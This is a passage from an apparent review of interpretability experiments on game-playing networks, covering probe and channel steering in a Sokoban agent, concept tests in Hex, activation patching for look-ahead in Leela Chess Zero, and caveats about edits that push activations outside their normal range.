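|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as long as the probe's, and some of them worked surprisingly well. For the agent's route in layer 3, the five random probes had an average success rate of 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of them must have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the puzzles. This is probably because disturbing the squares on the short route can be enough to make the agent avoid it, which leaves only one other route. The result for boxes in layer 3 is therefore the most convincing, since random vectors almost never worked there.

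A stricter control would add the same probe's vector for a wrong direction, which is just as long. Bush and colleagues' examples do provide some further evidence, because after an edit the probes decoded a new route that continued across unedited squares.

They also saved a checkpoint every million training steps for the first 50 million. At each checkpoint, they scored the probes and counted how many more of 1,000 puzzles the agent solved when it had five steps to think. The probe scores and the number of extra puzzles solved rose together. This fits the idea that the agent uses the decoded plan when it thinks for longer, but many abilities improve early in training, so the steering experiment is stronger evidence.

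Taufeeque and colleagues steered a similar agent without a probe, by editing the channels in which they had found its plans. In 10,000 situations, they measured how often an edit made the agent take a chosen alternative action. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for vectors from a box probe. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a probe.

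That 20.7% and the 98.8% for the agent's route in Bush and colleagues' study come from different tests, so they don't necessarily conflict. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the agent's channels scored low because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and many of the test situations involved a push. The same explanation probably applies to the probe. In the hand-made puzzles, the agent had to walk to a distant area before it could push anything, so its planned route was decisive.

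They also tested whether the agent needs these channels. At each step, they reset a channel's stored value to zero and let the network recompute it from the current board. This removed any long-term plan without producing a very unusual state. Resetting all 59 channels that hold routes lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Resetting a random 37 of them lowered it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels that do not hold routes.

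### Testing play in Hex

Lovering and colleagues gave the Hex agent positions where it had to use a concept to win, rather than editing its activations. To test the bridge, for example, they placed a bridge on the board, connected its two pieces to the player's edges, and built up the opponent's chain until the opponent was about to win. When the opponent moves into one of the bridge's two empty cells, the player must take the other or lose. They made 100 such boards for each concept. For dead cells, where no move wins by using the concept, they let the agent play on against itself and checked whether it wasted a move by filling a dead cell.

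By the end of training, the agent could use all the winning patterns, but it still wasted moves in about a quarter of the tests for negative concepts such as dead cells. The agent began to improve on these tests about halfway through training, and the full agent with search improved before the network's own move predictions did. Probe accuracy began to rise even later, except for the ladder patterns, which are easy for probes to detect. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds a concept first and that the network then learns it from the search.

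That account is plausible, but the search may first find a winning move rather than a concept. The player in the bridge test is one move from victory, and a search can find that move by trying it, without representing bridges. The order also depends on the researchers' choice to date the start of learning to the first checkpoint with a 5% improvement over the starting value. The same improvement in a pass rate and in a probe's accuracy may not reflect the same amount of learning.

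The study also does not show a causal link between the two results. Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the agent plays badly on the boards where a probe fails to detect the concept. They add that an agent could pass every test for the winning patterns by learning only to interrupt a chain that is about to win. A researcher could test for a link by subtracting the bridge probe's vector from the network's activations on the test boards and checking whether the agent fails to complete the bridge more often than when a random vector is subtracted.

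### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

The chess work on look-ahead mostly uses a different intervention, activation patching. Jenner and colleagues ran Leela's network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, for example with one pawn moved. They replaced the activations for one square in one layer of the first run with those from the second. If this made the network much less likely to choose the right move, that square held information the network needed. To avoid detecting only simple rules of thumb, they chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network.

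In the middle layers, one of the most important squares was the one where the player's *next* move would land, after the current move and the opponent's reply. Patching that square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any square not directly involved averaged 0.55.

The researchers also found an attention head in layer 12 that passes information from this square to the square where the current move lands. Setting that single connection to zero usually had little effect, but in more than 10% of puzzles it reduced the log odds by over 1.5. In another experiment, they blocked the connections that would let the network compute what the piece could do from its future square, which reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.

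None of these results depends on a probe. Jenner and colleagues used a probe only to show that the activations also identify the future move, with the 92% accuracy mentioned earlier. They modelled the probe's formula on that attention head, and the probe reached only 15% accuracy on an untrained network.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended probing and patching to later moves. If each side's move counts as one, the player's future moves are the third, fifth and seventh. Probes could predict where all three would land, though less accurately for more distant moves. Patching confirmed that the fifth move's square affects the network's choice in most types of puzzle, but the effect ranged from strong to barely detectable.

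The results differed for the opponent's replies, which are the second and fourth moves. Probes found information about these moves, but patching the squares where they land had no significant direct effect unless one of the player's own moves landed there too. Cruz suggests that the network may use the information indirectly, in a way that patching does not capture. For the second move, Jenner and colleagues suggest that patching may have no significant effect because the reply is often obvious in these puzzles, or because removing the opponent's best reply does not make the player's move any worse.

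Information can influence a network's output without deciding it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated the patching and attention experiments on puzzles that Leela solves in its middle layers but answers incorrectly in its final output, and found the same signs of look-ahead. To test whether a preference for safe play was overriding the solution, the researchers steered the network with a gradient, which measures how a small change in each activation would alter the final preference for a concept such as the opponent's threats. Steering layer 13 to reduce the emphasis on these threats recovered 71.7% of the failed puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above the results for random vectors.

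A gradient is computed from the network's output, so a small step along it must change the preference it measures. A probe's vector is computed only from activations and labels, so steering with it might not change that preference. When it does, that is stronger evidence that the probe found something the network uses. The sparse features of Lin and colleagues fall between the two. Lin and colleagues edit a feature by adding or subtracting the vector it contributes to the reconstruction of a layer's output, then measure the change in each move's probability.

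### Edits outside the normal range

An edit can create activations that never occur in a real game. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that always lie on or inside a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle, but taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside it. All three popular intervention methods they tested moved activations away from their normal distribution.

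Editing a network's activations can give them values that don't occur in normal play. This may not matter. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, the layer's output stays the same. But an unusual value may trigger a part of the network that is normally inactive. Suppose a Sokoban agent has an activation A that never exceeds 3 in normal play, and one neuron outputs max(0, A − 10), which pushes the agent towards the long route. Adding 12 to A would make the agent take the long route, as the researcher predicted, although A has no effect on the agent's normal choices.

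*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that this is hard to rule out in a real network, because nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason. Testing specific predictions reduces the risk. An accidental pathway could easily push an agent towards one of two routes, but it is unlikely to produce the correct legal moves for a thousand different Othello boards. Using the smallest α that works also helps, as does checking whether the effect grows steadily with α or appears suddenly once the activations leave their usual range. Grant and colleagues add a penalty that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, this made the edits more natural without making them less effective.

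### Reading a concept and writing it

The best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best direction for changing it. Suppose a layer's first activation is the concept's value plus some unrelated quantity n, and its second activation is n alone. A probe with weights (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly by subtracting the second activation from the first. But when the concept changes in a real game, only the first activation changes, so the natural edit is (1, 0). Adding the probe's vector would also lower the second activation, and the network would respond as if n had also changed.

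This could explain why Karvonen's edits blurred other pieces, and why a difference between averages sometimes steers better than a probe's vector. In this example, if n has the same average with and without the concept, subtracting the averages gives (1, 0). A failed edit may therefore mean only that the probe's vector is a poor way to write the concept into the activations.

### Other routes to the same move

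Editing a network's activations along a probe's direction can show that the direction affects play, but not that the network normally relies on it alone. Late in the game, for example, edits to Othello-GPT's board representation change its predictions, even though the network often finds the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board.

An edit can also fail because it changes too few layers. In Othello-GPT, such edits often left the predictions unchanged. In one example from Li and colleagues, the network restored a flipped disc to its original colour in the next layer, and the change lasted only after they repeated it in later layers. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suggest that later layers may still use information from before the edit, or that the network may compensate for the disruption, as some language models do. A researcher who sees no effect from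 editing one layer should therefore edit several together before concluding that the network does not use the concept.
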